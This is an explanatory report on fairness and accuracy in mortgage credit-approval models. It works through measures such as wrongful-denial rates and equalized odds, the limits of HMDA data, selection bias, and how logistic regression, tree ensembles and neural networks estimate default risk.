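# Fairness and accuracy in credit-approval models: how logistic regression, tree ensembles and neural networks compare on mortgage data

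## How an approval model decides, and how its accuracy and group gaps are measured

A credit-approval model estimates the risk of a loan from its application, and a lender uses the estimate to approve or deny the loan. In the 1950s and 1960s, individual loan officers judged the risk themselves (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022, *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*). Credit scores have since become a standard basis for that judgment, and researchers now test more flexible methods. This report compares three families of prediction model. Logistic regression bases its estimate on a weighted sum of the inputs. Tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient boosting, combine many branching if-then rules. Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of adjustable weights. Tree ensembles and neural networks can fit patterns that a weighted sum misses, so they may predict more accurately.

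Does a more accurate model also deny minority applicants more often? And if it does, can a lender correct that at little cost?

In *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending*, Lee and Floridi (2020) ran five methods on 100,000 US mortgage applications from 2011, and their results give some support for answering yes to the first question. Accuracy and the share of Black applicants denied both rose from a nearest-neighbour method (which uses the five most similar past applications) to logistic regression to random forest. Naive Bayes, a simple probability model that treats the inputs as independent, was an exception, as it was less accurate than random forest but denied far more Black applicants. However, any model that denies more people of every race also denies a larger share of Black applicants, so we can't conclude much from this pattern without knowing how a model reaches a denial and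 what each measure counts.

### From application to decision

When someone applies for a $150,000 mortgage, the median loan in Lee and Floridi's sample, the file includes inputs such as the applicant's income, the purpose and type of the loan, whether the owner will live in the house, and the median family income of the neighbourhood. The model uses these inputs to calculate a predicted risk between 0 and 1.

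What the number means depends on what the model learned to predict. A repayment label records whether the borrower repaid a granted loan or defaulted, and a model trained on it predicts default. A decision label records whether a past lender approved or denied the application, and a model trained on it predicts what such a lender would have done. (Neither label shows whether a denied applicant would have repaid.)

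Say the model puts this application at 0.12. Nothing follows from that until the lender sets a threshold, the predicted risk above which it denies. A profit-seeking lender can derive one. If it gains $g$ on a repaid loan and loses $l$ on a defaulted one, a loan with default risk $r$ breaks even when $(1-r)g = rl$, which gives

$$r = \frac{g}{g+l}.$$

In the credit-score case study in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), a bad loan costs the lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times what it forgoes by turning away a good customer, so the break-even risk is 18%. The application at 0.12 passes, while one at 0.19 fails, as would one at 0.90. However, *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that some scores only inform a human decision-maker, in which case there may be no fixed threshold to examine.

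### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Race is missing from the list of inputs because US law bars lenders from using it in credit decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, states in *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* that a creditor "shall not consider race" in any aspect of a credit transaction.

A lender that breaks this rule, by feeding race into the model or by setting a different threshold for one group, commits disparate treatment: it treats people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact needs no such step. It arises when a policy that is neutral on its face falls disproportionately on a protected group without adequate justification. Kumar and colleagues describe how such a case has traditionally run. The plaintiff points to a specific policy and shows its disproportionate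 effect. The lender may answer that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the lender refused a less discriminatory alternative, which for a credit model means another model that serves the lender's purpose comparably well with a smaller group disparity. (The CFPB removed disparate-impact claims from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act with *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a change now under challenge in court, while the Supreme Court has recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act since 2015.)

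A model that is not given race as an input can still produce an impact of this kind, because permitted inputs can be proxies for race or ethnicity. Lee and Floridi found that loan type was one such proxy. For an otherwise typical application in their sample, the estimated probability that the applicant was Black was 36% if the Federal Housing Administration insured the loan and 19% if it did not. Leaving race out therefore proves little about a model's effects, which have to be measured.

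### One model, two groups

Suppose a model decides on 2,000 applications, half from group A and half from group B. Suppose also that we know every applicant's true outcome, which is never possible in practice.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Would repay, but the model denies | 45 | 80 |
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Would default, and the model denies | 60 | 120 |
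| Denial rate | 10.5% | 20% |
| Wrongful-denial rate | 5% | 10% |
| Share of would-be defaulters denied | 60% | 60% |
| Share of denied applicants who would default | 57.1% | 60% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the true outcome. The model approves 1,575 people who would repay and denies 180 who would default, so it gets 1,755 of 2,000 right, or 87.75%. That is only 2.75 percentage points better than approving everybody, which would score 85% because 300 of the 2,000 would default. Accuracy is also higher in group A (91.5%) than in group B (84%).

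Accuracy depends heavily on how rare default is and where the threshold sits, so researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve) instead. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. Here 300 would-be defaulters and 1,700 would-be repayers form 510,000 pairs, and an AUC of 0.80 would mean that the model ranks the defaulter as riskier in 408,000 of them. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing model families, but it can also rise when a model better orders people far from the threshold, where the ordering doesn't affect decisions.

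The simplest measure of the difference between groups is the denial-rate gap, which is one group's denial rate minus the other's. With denial rates of 20% for the protected group and 10.5% for the reference group, the gap is 9.5 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio is the protected group's approval rate divided by the reference group's, here 80% divided by 89.5%, or 0.89.

The approval ratio of 0.89 can be judged against a rule of thumb from employment law. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, quote the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, under which agencies generally took a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The example's ratio is well above 0.8, yet the model denies B almost twice as often as A. Most applicants in both groups are approved, so the ratio of approval rates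 stays close to 1 even when denial rates differ greatly. With A's approval rate at 89.5%, the model could deny 28.4% of group B, 2.7 times A's denial rate, and still meet the four-fifths rule.

Neither figure accounts for who would have repaid. Kumar and colleagues note that comparing approval rates alone is usually not enough in a credit case, because higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare *qualified* applicants. The wrongful-denial rate comes closer to that comparison. It is the share the model denies among applicants who deserve approval according to the study's label. The rate is 5% in group A (45 of 900) and 10% in group B (80 of 800), so a creditworthy applicant in group B is twice as likely to be wrongly denied.

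Hardt and colleagues built two criteria on this idea. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, so wrongful-denial rates must match. Equalized odds requires that and also equal treatment of those who would default. The model in the example meets the part about defaulters, since it denies 60% of them in each group, and fails the part about repayers. (Hardt and colleagues would call a loan granted to a defaulter a "false positive". In work on criminal risk scores the same term means a harmless person flagged as dangerous, which in lending corresponds to a wrongful denial.)

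The choice of measure can reverse the answer to the opening question. A perfect model would deny exactly the 100 people in A and the 200 in B who would default. Neither group would have any wrongful denials, but the denial-rate gap would grow from 9.5 points to 10, and the adverse impact ratio would fall from 0.894 to 0.889. Greater accuracy can therefore end one kind of unfairness while making another slightly worse. Hardt and colleagues use a case like this to argue against demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates and so would rule out even the perfect predictor. They add that a lender could meet this requirement by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. Equalized odds, by contrast, gets easier to satisfy as prediction improves. But their objection to demographic parity holds only if the label is right. If some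 of B's 200 "defaulters" are people whom a past lender refused out of prejudice, a model that reproduces the label perfectly also reproduces that prejudice.

These figures are also limited in what they can reveal about causes. Hardt and colleagues showed this with two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate score combines financial activity with a stand-in for race, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it uses only something like wealth, which differs between groups and directly determines repayment. Most people would judge the two scores differently, but the joint distribution of race, score and outcome is identical in both worlds, so every measure described above has the same value in each.

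### Why the measures conflict

Lenders and their critics often argue from different measures. A third common measure is predictive parity, which holds when the same share of denied applicants in each group turn out to be bad risks. In the example the shares are close, at 57.1% for A and 60% for B. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) distinguishes predictive parity, which compares outcomes among people who received the same decision, from equal error rates, which compare decisions among people with the same outcome.

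It would be convenient to have both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that in general one cannot. The setting was a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis bore out both findings, and tied them together with one equation. In lending terms, let $w$ be the wrongful-denial rate, $d$ the group's default rate, $v$ the share of denied applicants who would default, and $c$ the share of would-be defaulters whom the model denies. Then

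$$w = \frac{d}{1-d}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot c.$$

This follows from the counts alone. For group A, the calculation is 100/900 × 45/60 × 0.6 = 5%, and for group B it is 200/800 × 80/120 × 0.6 = 10%.

Now try to make everything equal. If $v$ and $c$ are the same in both groups, only the first factor differs, 1/9 for A against 1/4 for B, and B's wrongful-denial rate has to be 2.25 times A's. Start from the other end and bring B's wrongful-denial rate down to A's 5% while keeping $c$ at 60%. The model then denies 40 good applicants in B and 120 bad ones, so 75% of its denials in B are correct against 57% in A, and predictive parity is gone. (A denial-rate gap of 5.5 points remains even so.)

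*Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that a model can satisfy both equal opportunity and predictive parity if the other error rate is allowed to differ between groups. In this example, the equation implies that a model with a 5% wrongful-denial rate and 57.1% correct denials in both groups could deny only about 27% of B's would-be defaulters, compared with 60% of A's. It would approve nearly three-quarters of the bad loans in group B, which would be expensive for the lender and arguably would not help the borrowers.

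One might hope that the trouble lies in the threshold, and that the predicted risks themselves could be fair in every sense. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed off that route. They asked for calibration within groups, meaning that among applicants with a predicted risk of 20%, one in five defaults whichever group they belong to. They also asked that future repayers have the same average score in both groups, and that future defaulters do too. The example shows why these demands collide. Call the repayers' average score $x$ and the defaulters' $y$. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its default rate, so

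$$0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2.$$

The only solution is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which means the model predicts perfectly, giving every repayer a risk of zero and every defaulter a risk of one. If the groups had the same default rate, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. The conditions can all hold only in these two cases, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that satisfying them even approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal default rates.

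The theorem holds for any method of scoring, including logistic regression, neural networks and loan officers' judgment. When a study finds a model unfair on one of these measures, the result may reflect the groups' different repayment rates more than the model family. A comparison of families can show whether one has a smaller gap than another on the same applicants, by the same measure.

### Comparing models at the same denial rate

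Even that comparison can easily mislead, because a gap depends on the threshold as well as the model. Suppose the lender in the example relaxes its threshold until denials halve in each group, to 5.25% and 10%. The denial-rate gap falls from 9.5 points to 4.75, and the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.89 to 0.95, although the model is unchanged and still denies B almost twice as often. If one study reported a random forest at the looser threshold and another reported a logistic regression at the stricter one, the forest would look twice as fair only because of the difference in thresholds.

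Giving both models the same threshold doesn't solve this, because two types of model can spread their predicted risks differently. A threshold of 0.5 may deny 5% of applicants under one and 15% under the other. The sound procedure is to fix the overall denial rate, say at the example's 305 in 2,000, adjust each model's threshold until it denies that many applicants, and then compare which applicants each model denies.

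The mix of applications in a dataset can distort the ratio in the same way. Lee and Floridi drew equal numbers of approved and denied applications. In that sample, lenders approved 52% of white applicants and 29% of Black applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.56. In the full data, lenders approved 75.6% of applications. Weighting the sample to match that rate gives approval rates of roughly 77% and 56%, and a ratio of about 0.73. The weighted ratio still fails the four-fifths rule, but by much less, even though the lenders' decisions are the same.

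With denial rates held equal, models can be compared on accuracy and fairness together. A model is on the trade-off frontier if no available alternative is at least as good on both and better on one. Lee and Floridi measured fairness by the share of Black applicants denied. In their comparison, naive Bayes is not on the frontier because random forest was more accurate and its denial rate for Black applicants was 10.7 percentage points lower. A single decision tree was more accurate than logistic regression, but its denial rate for Black applicants was 3.8 points higher, so choosing between them means deciding how much to value accuracy relative to fairness. Hurlin and colleagues use the same idea, which economists call a Pareto front, to discard credit models that another model beats on both fairness and performance.

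A fairness correction changes the training data, the training objective or the decision rule to narrow a group gap. It may improve both accuracy and fairness if the lender's current model lies off the frontier. If the model is on the frontier, the lender can improve one only by worsening the other, and the size of that trade-off depends heavily on which gap it wants to narrow.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to calculate how much profit a lender would keep under different rules. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but under it Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2%, and equal approval rates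 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit so much because the scores predicted default less well for some groups, and the rule requires the lender to be as inaccurate for every group as it is for the group whose defaults it predicts worst.

These costs are based on a single credit score and a broad definition of default. People with a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans, had an 18% chance of defaulting on some account but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a new loan. Every rule except the single threshold also sets its cutoffs by race, which a US lender may not do. The figures are best read as a ranking of the fairness definitions by cost. Giving creditworthy applicants of every group the same chance of a loan cost less than a quarter as much as giving every group the same approval rate.

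## What mortgage data record and what they leave out

Hardt and colleagues could calculate how much profit a lender would lose under each fairness rule because their data showed who later fell behind on payments. Most public research on mortgage approval instead uses HMDA data, the records of applications that lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. These records show what lenders decided, but not whether borrowers repaid their loans.

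### Who reports, and which fields

Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) in 1975 over concerns about redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods because of their residents' race. At first lenders published only totals. Amendments in 1989 added individual applications, including unsuccessful ones, with each applicant's race, sex and income, and the first loan-by-loan file became public in October 1991, according to the CFPB's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019).

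Banks, savings associations, credit unions and mortgage companies report if they lend enough. For 2024, the threshold was 25 closed-end loans (ordinary mortgages) or 200 open-end credit lines in each of the two preceding years, according to MBA Newslink's *Chart of the Week*. The latest release covers 2025 and includes 4,782 institutions, according to the FFIEC (2026), the council of federal regulators that publishes the files. The number of applications changes with interest rates and the housing market. CFPB's *FFIEC Publishes 2023 Data on Mortgage Lending* gives 10 million for 2023, down from 14.3 million in 2022. García and Garriga's *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (2026) estimates that the data cover about 95% of US mortgage activity, while Richardson's *Lending Trends by Borrower and Neighborhood Characteristics* estimates that they cover about 88% of applications.

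The CFPB's *Summary of 2023 Data on Mortgage Lending* counts 48 data points on the applicant, the property and the transaction. Many were added in 2018 under an expansion that Congress ordered after the financial crisis. The expansion gave researchers the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments as a share of monthly income), the combined loan-to-value ratio (all loans on the home as a share of its value), the property's value and the reasons for a denial. Lee and Floridi used records from 2011, before the expansion.

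To protect applicants' privacy, the CFPB publishes lenders' data without the credit score, the exact dates, the property's address, the loan's identifying number or the result from the lender's automated underwriting system, the software that gives a first recommendation on the application. (García and Garriga list that recommendation among the public fields, which contradicts the official notice.) The agency also makes other fields less precise, such as by rounding loan amounts to the midpoint of a $10,000 interval and giving exact debt-to-income ratios only from 36% up to 50%.

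García and Garriga found that denial rates stay at 8% to 10% for debt-to-income ratios between 20% and 50%, then climb to over 80% for ratios above 60%. Most of the climb happens between 50% and 60%, which the public file groups into a single range. A model trained on that file can't distinguish an applicant at 51% from one at 59%.

The public file's lack of credit scores is a bigger problem. In García and Garriga's data on more than 30 million home-purchase applications from 2018 to 2024, lenders denied 27.2% of Black applicants and 12.1% of white applicants. Comparing applicants with similar recorded finances at the same lender reduces the gap from 15.1 percentage points to 7.8. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in credit scores and some from unequal treatment, but researchers can't separate the two using the public file.

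Regulators such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, have the full file. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev, 2024), written at the OCC, uses 2018 records with credit scores for 2,067,993 applications for conventional 30-year purchase loans. Even these records lack information a loan officer usually sees, such as the applicant's employment history.

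### What a decision label can show

HMDA data provide a decision label for nearly every application that lenders decided, which is partly why Tenev chose to model decisions. But such a model copies past lenders, so its accuracy is only the rate at which it agrees with them. Suppose lenders denied 100 applications, 30 of them from people who would have repaid. A model that approves those 30 people makes better decisions than the lenders did, but each of those approvals lowers its measured accuracy.

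The label also depends on which applications a researcher counts. García and Garriga follow the usual practice of dividing denials by denials plus granted loans, which leaves out applications that applicants withdrew or never completed. The omitted applications may not be random. Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, examined over 37 million applications and found that Black borrowers were 41% more likely than white borrowers to have incomplete ones. If some of these borrowers gave up because they expected a denial or because the lender was slow to help, the decision label does not record that.

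The file counts applications, so someone whom one lender denies and another approves appears twice, once with each label. It also leaves out people who never applied. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues repeated Lee and Floridi's comparison using 2021 records in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025). They argue that past discrimination has left people of colour underrepresented in such data.

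### What a repayment label can show

To learn whether loans were repaid, researchers match HMDA records to payment histories from loan servicers, the companies that collect borrowers' monthly payments. The public HMDA file has no loan numbers, so researchers match loans on several other details. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used loan amount, location, year and lender name to link 16 million purchase loans and 24 million refinance loans to HMDA data. Their repayment data came from a credit bureau, and they used the link to check their estimates of borrowers' race and income. Researchers can confuse two similar loans in the same area, and the rounding of loan amounts since 2018 makes this more likely.

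A repayment label comes closer to what a lender wants to predict, but it exists only for granted loans. Lenders choose whom to approve, often using information the dataset lacks, so the granted loans are a skewed sample of applications.

Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical in the data, with the same income, debts and credit score. Half of them have savings, which the loan officer sees on their bank statements but the dataset doesn't record.

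| | Applicants | Would default | Approved | Defaults among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With savings | 500 | 20 (4%) | 500 | 20 |
| Without savings | 500 | 100 (20%) | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 600 | 40 (6.7%) |

A model trained on the 600 granted loans gives every applicant with this profile a risk of 6.7%, when the true figure is 12%. If the lender breaks even at 10% and lets the model replace its loan officers, it will approve all 1,000 applicants and lose money. Testing the model on past loans won't reveal the mistake, because the test loans were also approved by those officers.

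The error can also differ by race. Suppose the officers were stricter with Black applicants and approved only those with savings. Loans to Black borrowers with this profile would then default at 4%, and Black applicants would look safer in the data than white applicants with the same true risk. Past unfair denials, which make a group look worse in decision data, can therefore make it look safer in repayment data. If lenders denied everyone with some other profile, such as no credit history, the data would contain no repayment labels for it, and the model would have to extrapolate from other kinds of borrower.

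### Reject inference

Reject inference means estimating how denied applicants would have repaid. A simple version trains a model on the granted loans, uses it to predict outcomes for the denied applicants, and then retrains on both. In the example, this method predicts 27 defaults among the 400 people the officers denied, but the true number is 80. It can't account for the savings because it only reuses data from the granted loans. Correcting the estimate requires outside evidence about the denied applicants.

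Blattner and Nelson used credit reports to check whether each mortgage applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line in the 24 months after applying. This gave them evidence on rejected applicants too, since 91% of those in their data had some credit product.

This measure of default on other debts is an imperfect substitute for mortgage default. Among people who got a mortgage, 42% of those it counted as defaulting also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with under 6% of all borrowers. But it identified only 35% of those who fell behind. It is good enough to rank groups of applicants by risk but much less reliable for any one person.

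### How much less credit scores reveal about some groups

Blattner and Nelson had outcomes for both approved and rejected applicants, so they could examine whether credit scores work equally well for everyone. They combined credit reports on 50 million anonymous consumers with property deeds, lender records and a marketing dataset. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses and put all minority applicants in one group.

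VantageScore 3.0, the credit score studied, had an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. For the poorest quarter of applicants it was 0.787, against 0.868 for the rest. The reported differences of 7% and 9% make these gaps look small because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The score's improvement over guessing was 16% smaller for minority applicants and 22% smaller for low-income ones.

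Two things could explain why the score is less informative for borrowers who aren't white. The first is the model, since a formula fitted mostly to white borrowers might suit other people badly, and the law stops a lender from fitting a separate one for each race. The second is the credit file. When someone has only one or two accounts, any formula has little to predict from.

Blattner and Nelson tested the first explanation by training their own models on 364,979 applicants. The AUC gap between non-minority and minority applicants was 0.049 with logistic regression, 0.046 with random forest and 0.047 with gradient boosting. The gap was 0.047 or 0.048 when they trained a separate model for each group, and no lower than 0.044 when they gave both groups equal weight in training.

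Differences in credit files explained more, accounting for 46% of the gap by minority status and 53% of the gap by income. The score's AUC rose from 0.72 for people with one or two accounts to 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The AUC was also lower for people with a serious default in their past. The rest of the gap, which is harder to explain, was concentrated among people with no past default and may reflect less stable incomes or first defaults that never reached the credit bureau.

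Changing the model family can't fix this kind of problem. If two applicants have identical files but only one will repay, every model must give them the same risk. A better model can still make fuller use of a file. The tree ensembles raised the AUC for both groups by about 0.05 over logistic regression, which had only 35 of the 219 variables to work with. Adding more data doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between groups, which stayed the same when the researchers added payday loan records.

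### What better information would change

An AUC gap doesn't say how many people lose a mortgage because of it. To estimate that, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a lender that sees two noisy signals of an applicant's true creditworthiness: the credit score, and everything else in the application. A sensible lender gives a noisy signal less weight and leans more on the average for similar applicants. If the score $s$ were the only signal, the lender's estimate would be

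$$\hat\theta = w s + (1-w)\mu, \qquad w = \frac{V}{V+N},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average creditworthiness, $V$ is how much creditworthiness varies within the group and $N$ is the variance of the noise in the score. The study's estimates are $V = 28.73$ and $N = 0.50$ for non-minority applicants, and $V = 15.96$ and $N = 2.46$ for minority applicants. The score would then get 98% of the weight for a non-minority applicant and 87% for a minority applicant. A minority applicant with an excellent score would be pulled further back towards the average, and that average is also lower.

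To estimate the noise, the researchers needed to know how risky the borrowers at the edge of approval were. They used the Community Reinvestment Act, under which regulators periodically examine whether banks serve their whole community. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, so the additional loans go to people who would otherwise have narrowly missed out. Among these marginal borrowers, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of non-minority borrowers defaulted, compared with averages of 5.5% and 4.2%. If lenders knew nothing about risk, marginal and average borrowers would default equally often, so the smaller difference for minority borrowers is consistent with lenders knowing less about them. But this evidence is weak on its own, because the standard errors on the marginal rates are 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points, about as large as the differences.

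The researchers then made credit scores in the model equally precise for both groups and changed nothing else, so the groups' default risks still differed. Minority applicants' approval rate rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, while the non-minority rate stayed at 54.5%. This cut the gap from 17.1 percentage points to 9.1. Nearly half of the gain came from fewer mistaken denials of people whom a lender would have approved if it had known their true risk. The gap for low-income applicants fell only from 17.8 points to 17.0, partly because better information also revealed that some applicants were too risky.

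So better information could remove nearly half of the approval gap by minority status, but the exact share is uncertain. The model assumes that lenders know how noisy each group's scores are and adjust for it, which they may not do by race. It also counts an application as rejected if no new mortgage appeared within three quarters, even if the applicant changed their mind. This helps explain why its approval rates are so low. By comparison, García and Garriga found in HMDA data that lenders denied between 17% and 30% of refinancing applications, depending on interest rates.

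### Two habits that distort comparisons

Because a model can score well by approving almost everyone, many researchers resample until denials are as common as approvals, as Lee and Floridi did. Besides changing the adverse impact ratio, this inflates every predicted risk. If lenders deny a share $\pi$ of real applications, an application with a true denial probability $p$ gets a probability $p'$ in the balanced data, where

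$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

García and Garriga report that lenders denied 15.3% of applications to buy a main home in 2024. At that rate, a model trained on data balanced to contain equal numbers of denials and approvals gives an application with a 15.3% chance of denial a predicted risk of 50%. A threshold of 0.5 would then deny every application with more than a 15.3% chance of denial.

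Balanced test data also make accuracy misleading. A model that denies 60% of the applications lenders denied and 10% of those they approved would be 75% accurate on balanced data, and 86% of its denials would match a lender's. On the real mix, it would be 85.4% accurate, barely above the 84.7% it would get by approving everybody, and only 52% of its denials would match. The AUC and the wrongful-denial rate don't change, provided the model and threshold stay fixed, because neither depends on the share of applications that lenders denied. Researchers can safely balance the training data if they adjust the predicted risks back to the real mix afterwards and test on that mix.

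Researchers also tend to drop applicants whose race is missing. Richardson reports that about 600,000 of the 5.3 million loans granted in 2024, or 11%, had no race or ethnicity recorded, leaves them out of the demographic figures, and warns that their share is growing. The share is probably higher among applications, since García and Garriga had usable race data for only about 85% of theirs. If an applicant declines to answer in person, the lender may record race from appearance or surname, so missing entries more likely come from online and telephone applications.

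Purchased loans add to the missing race data. A year of HMDA data includes mortgages that institutions bought as well as applications they decided (CFPB, *2023 Mortgage Market Activity and Trends*, 2024). Fortune's *Banks are omitting data about race from home loans* (2024) reports that 90% of loans sold to third parties lose their race data. A study of approvals should exclude these purchases anyway, because buying a loan involves no decision on an application.

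Dropping the remaining blanks does little harm if they are a random sample of each group, but they may not be. In the earlier example, two groups of 1,000 applicants had denial rates of 10.5% and 20%. Suppose 150 people in each give no race. Those in group A are denied at the same rate as the rest of the group. In group B, 60 of the 150 are denied, perhaps because people who expect discrimination are more likely both to leave the question blank and to have weak applications. Dropping the blanks lowers group B's measured denial rate to 140 out of 850, or 16.5%, and shrinks the gap between the groups from 9.5 points to 6. If the blanks in group B came mostly from strong applicants, the measured gap would be too large instead. Meehan and Park keep "race not provided" as a separate category, which at least lets readers see whether these applicants fare differently from the rest.

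## How the three model families turn an application into a risk estimate

Two lenders with the same past loan data can give the same applicant different risk estimates if they use different model families, because each family combines the inputs differently. The difference is clearest when two inputs interact, so that the effect of one depends on the other. For example, the lenders might have data on 10,000 past loans with two yes-or-no inputs, whether the debt-to-income ratio is high and whether the loan-to-value ratio is high.

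| | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7,000 | 140 | 2% |
| High debt-to-income only | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| High loan-to-value only | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Both | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The numbers are invented, but the jump in the last row is plausible. A borrower with heavy debts who runs short of money can often sell the house and pay off the mortgage, but not when the house is worth little more than the loan.

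### Logistic regression

Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the number of defaults per repaid loan:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_mx_m.$$

Training chooses the weights that minimise the log loss. A loan that defaulted adds $-\ln p$ to the loss and a repaid loan adds $-\ln(1-p)$, so confident mistakes add the most.

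Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so each input multiplies the odds of default by the same factor whatever else the application contains. In the example, the odds are 2/98 for borrowers with neither problem and 4/96 for those with one, which is 2.04 times as high. Extrapolating to borrowers with both problems gives odds of 2/98 × 2.04 × 2.04 = 0.085, or a default risk of 7.8%, compared with a true risk of 20%.

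A lender that had almost never granted loans to people with both problems would lack the last row of data and get an estimate like 7.8%. With that row included, the best additive fit to all 10,000 loans gives 18.1% for applicants with both problems, 1.7% for those with neither and 5.9% for those with only one. The fit now overstates the risk of applicants with a single problem by almost half.

Lenders have long corrected such errors by hand when they build scorecards, which are points tables, many of them derived from logistic regression. To handle a curved relationship, the modeller cuts an input into bins and gives each bin its own weight. García and Garriga found denial rates that were flat up to a debt-to-income ratio of 50% and steep above it, a pattern that would need this treatment. The modeller can instead replace each category with its weight of evidence, the logarithm of its ratio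 of good loans to bad ones. *Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (Gunnarsson, vanden Broucke and colleagues, 2021) uses this method for non-numeric inputs.

Bins don't help with interactions. For those, the modeller adds an extra input that equals 1 only when both problems are present:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -3.89 + 0.71\,x_1 + 0.71\,x_2 + 1.08\,x_1x_2.$$

This model reproduces all four default rates exactly, but someone has to think of the term. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and most of them are useless.

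### Tree ensembles

A decision tree finds such combinations by repeatedly splitting the loans in two. At each step the algorithm tries every input and cut-off, and keeps the split that best separates good loans from bad. A common measure is the Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the branch's default rate. It is zero when all loans in a branch ended the same way. Splitting the example on debt-to-income produces one branch with a 12% default rate and another with 2.25%, and lowers the average impurity from 0.0805 to 0.0774. Splitting each branch again on loan-to-value produces the four rows of the table, including the one with a 20% default rate.

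A single tree that keeps splitting will soon fit noise. If a final branch holds only 25 loans with a true default rate of 20%, the default rate observed in the data will typically be off by 8 percentage points. Both kinds of tree ensemble reduce this problem, in different ways.

A random forest grows hundreds of trees, each on a random resample of the loans, and considers only a random selection of inputs at each split. It then averages their estimates. If each tree's estimate has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two trees have correlation $\rho$, the average of $B$ trees has variance

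$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\sigma^2.$$

Adding trees to a random forest reduces only the part of its variance that the trees don't share. Selecting inputs at random reduces the shared part by making the trees less alike. With 500 trees and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the forest's variance is about 30% of a single tree's.

Gradient boosting grows small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Say it starts by giving every loan in the example the overall default rate of 4.2%. That is 15.8 points too low for borrowers with both problems. The next tree isolates them and raises their log-odds by

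$$\eta\cdot\frac{\text{average error}}{p(1-p)},$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ keeps each correction small. With $\eta = 0.3$, their estimate rises to 12.5% after one tree and 14.9% after two, and further trees bring it close to 20%. This works only if each tree can make at least two splits in a row. Boosting with one-split trees is additive in log-odds, and so it misses interactions just as plain logistic regression does.

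### Neural networks

A neural network builds its own intermediate inputs. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the example, a unit that calculates $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ gives 1 when both problems are present and 0 otherwise, which matches the hand-made interaction term. Two more units can pass $x_1$ and $x_2$ along unchanged, and the output layer combines all three values into a risk estimate.

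Nobody sets these weights by hand. They start out random, and gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight $w$ a little in the direction that reduces the log loss $L$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

Suppose the network currently gives borrowers with both problems a default risk of 8%. Each default among them pushes the estimate up in proportion to the error of 0.92, and each repaid loan pushes it down in proportion to the error of 0.08. There are four repaid loans for every default, so the estimate rises, because the downward pushes total only 0.32. It stops rising at 20%, where the upward and downward pushes are equal.

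A network with many units can also fit noise, so modellers penalise large weights or switch off random units during training. Finding good settings can take many trials. Gunnarsson and colleagues tried one configuration of logistic regression, 108 of gradient boosting and 2,016 of a network with five hidden layers.

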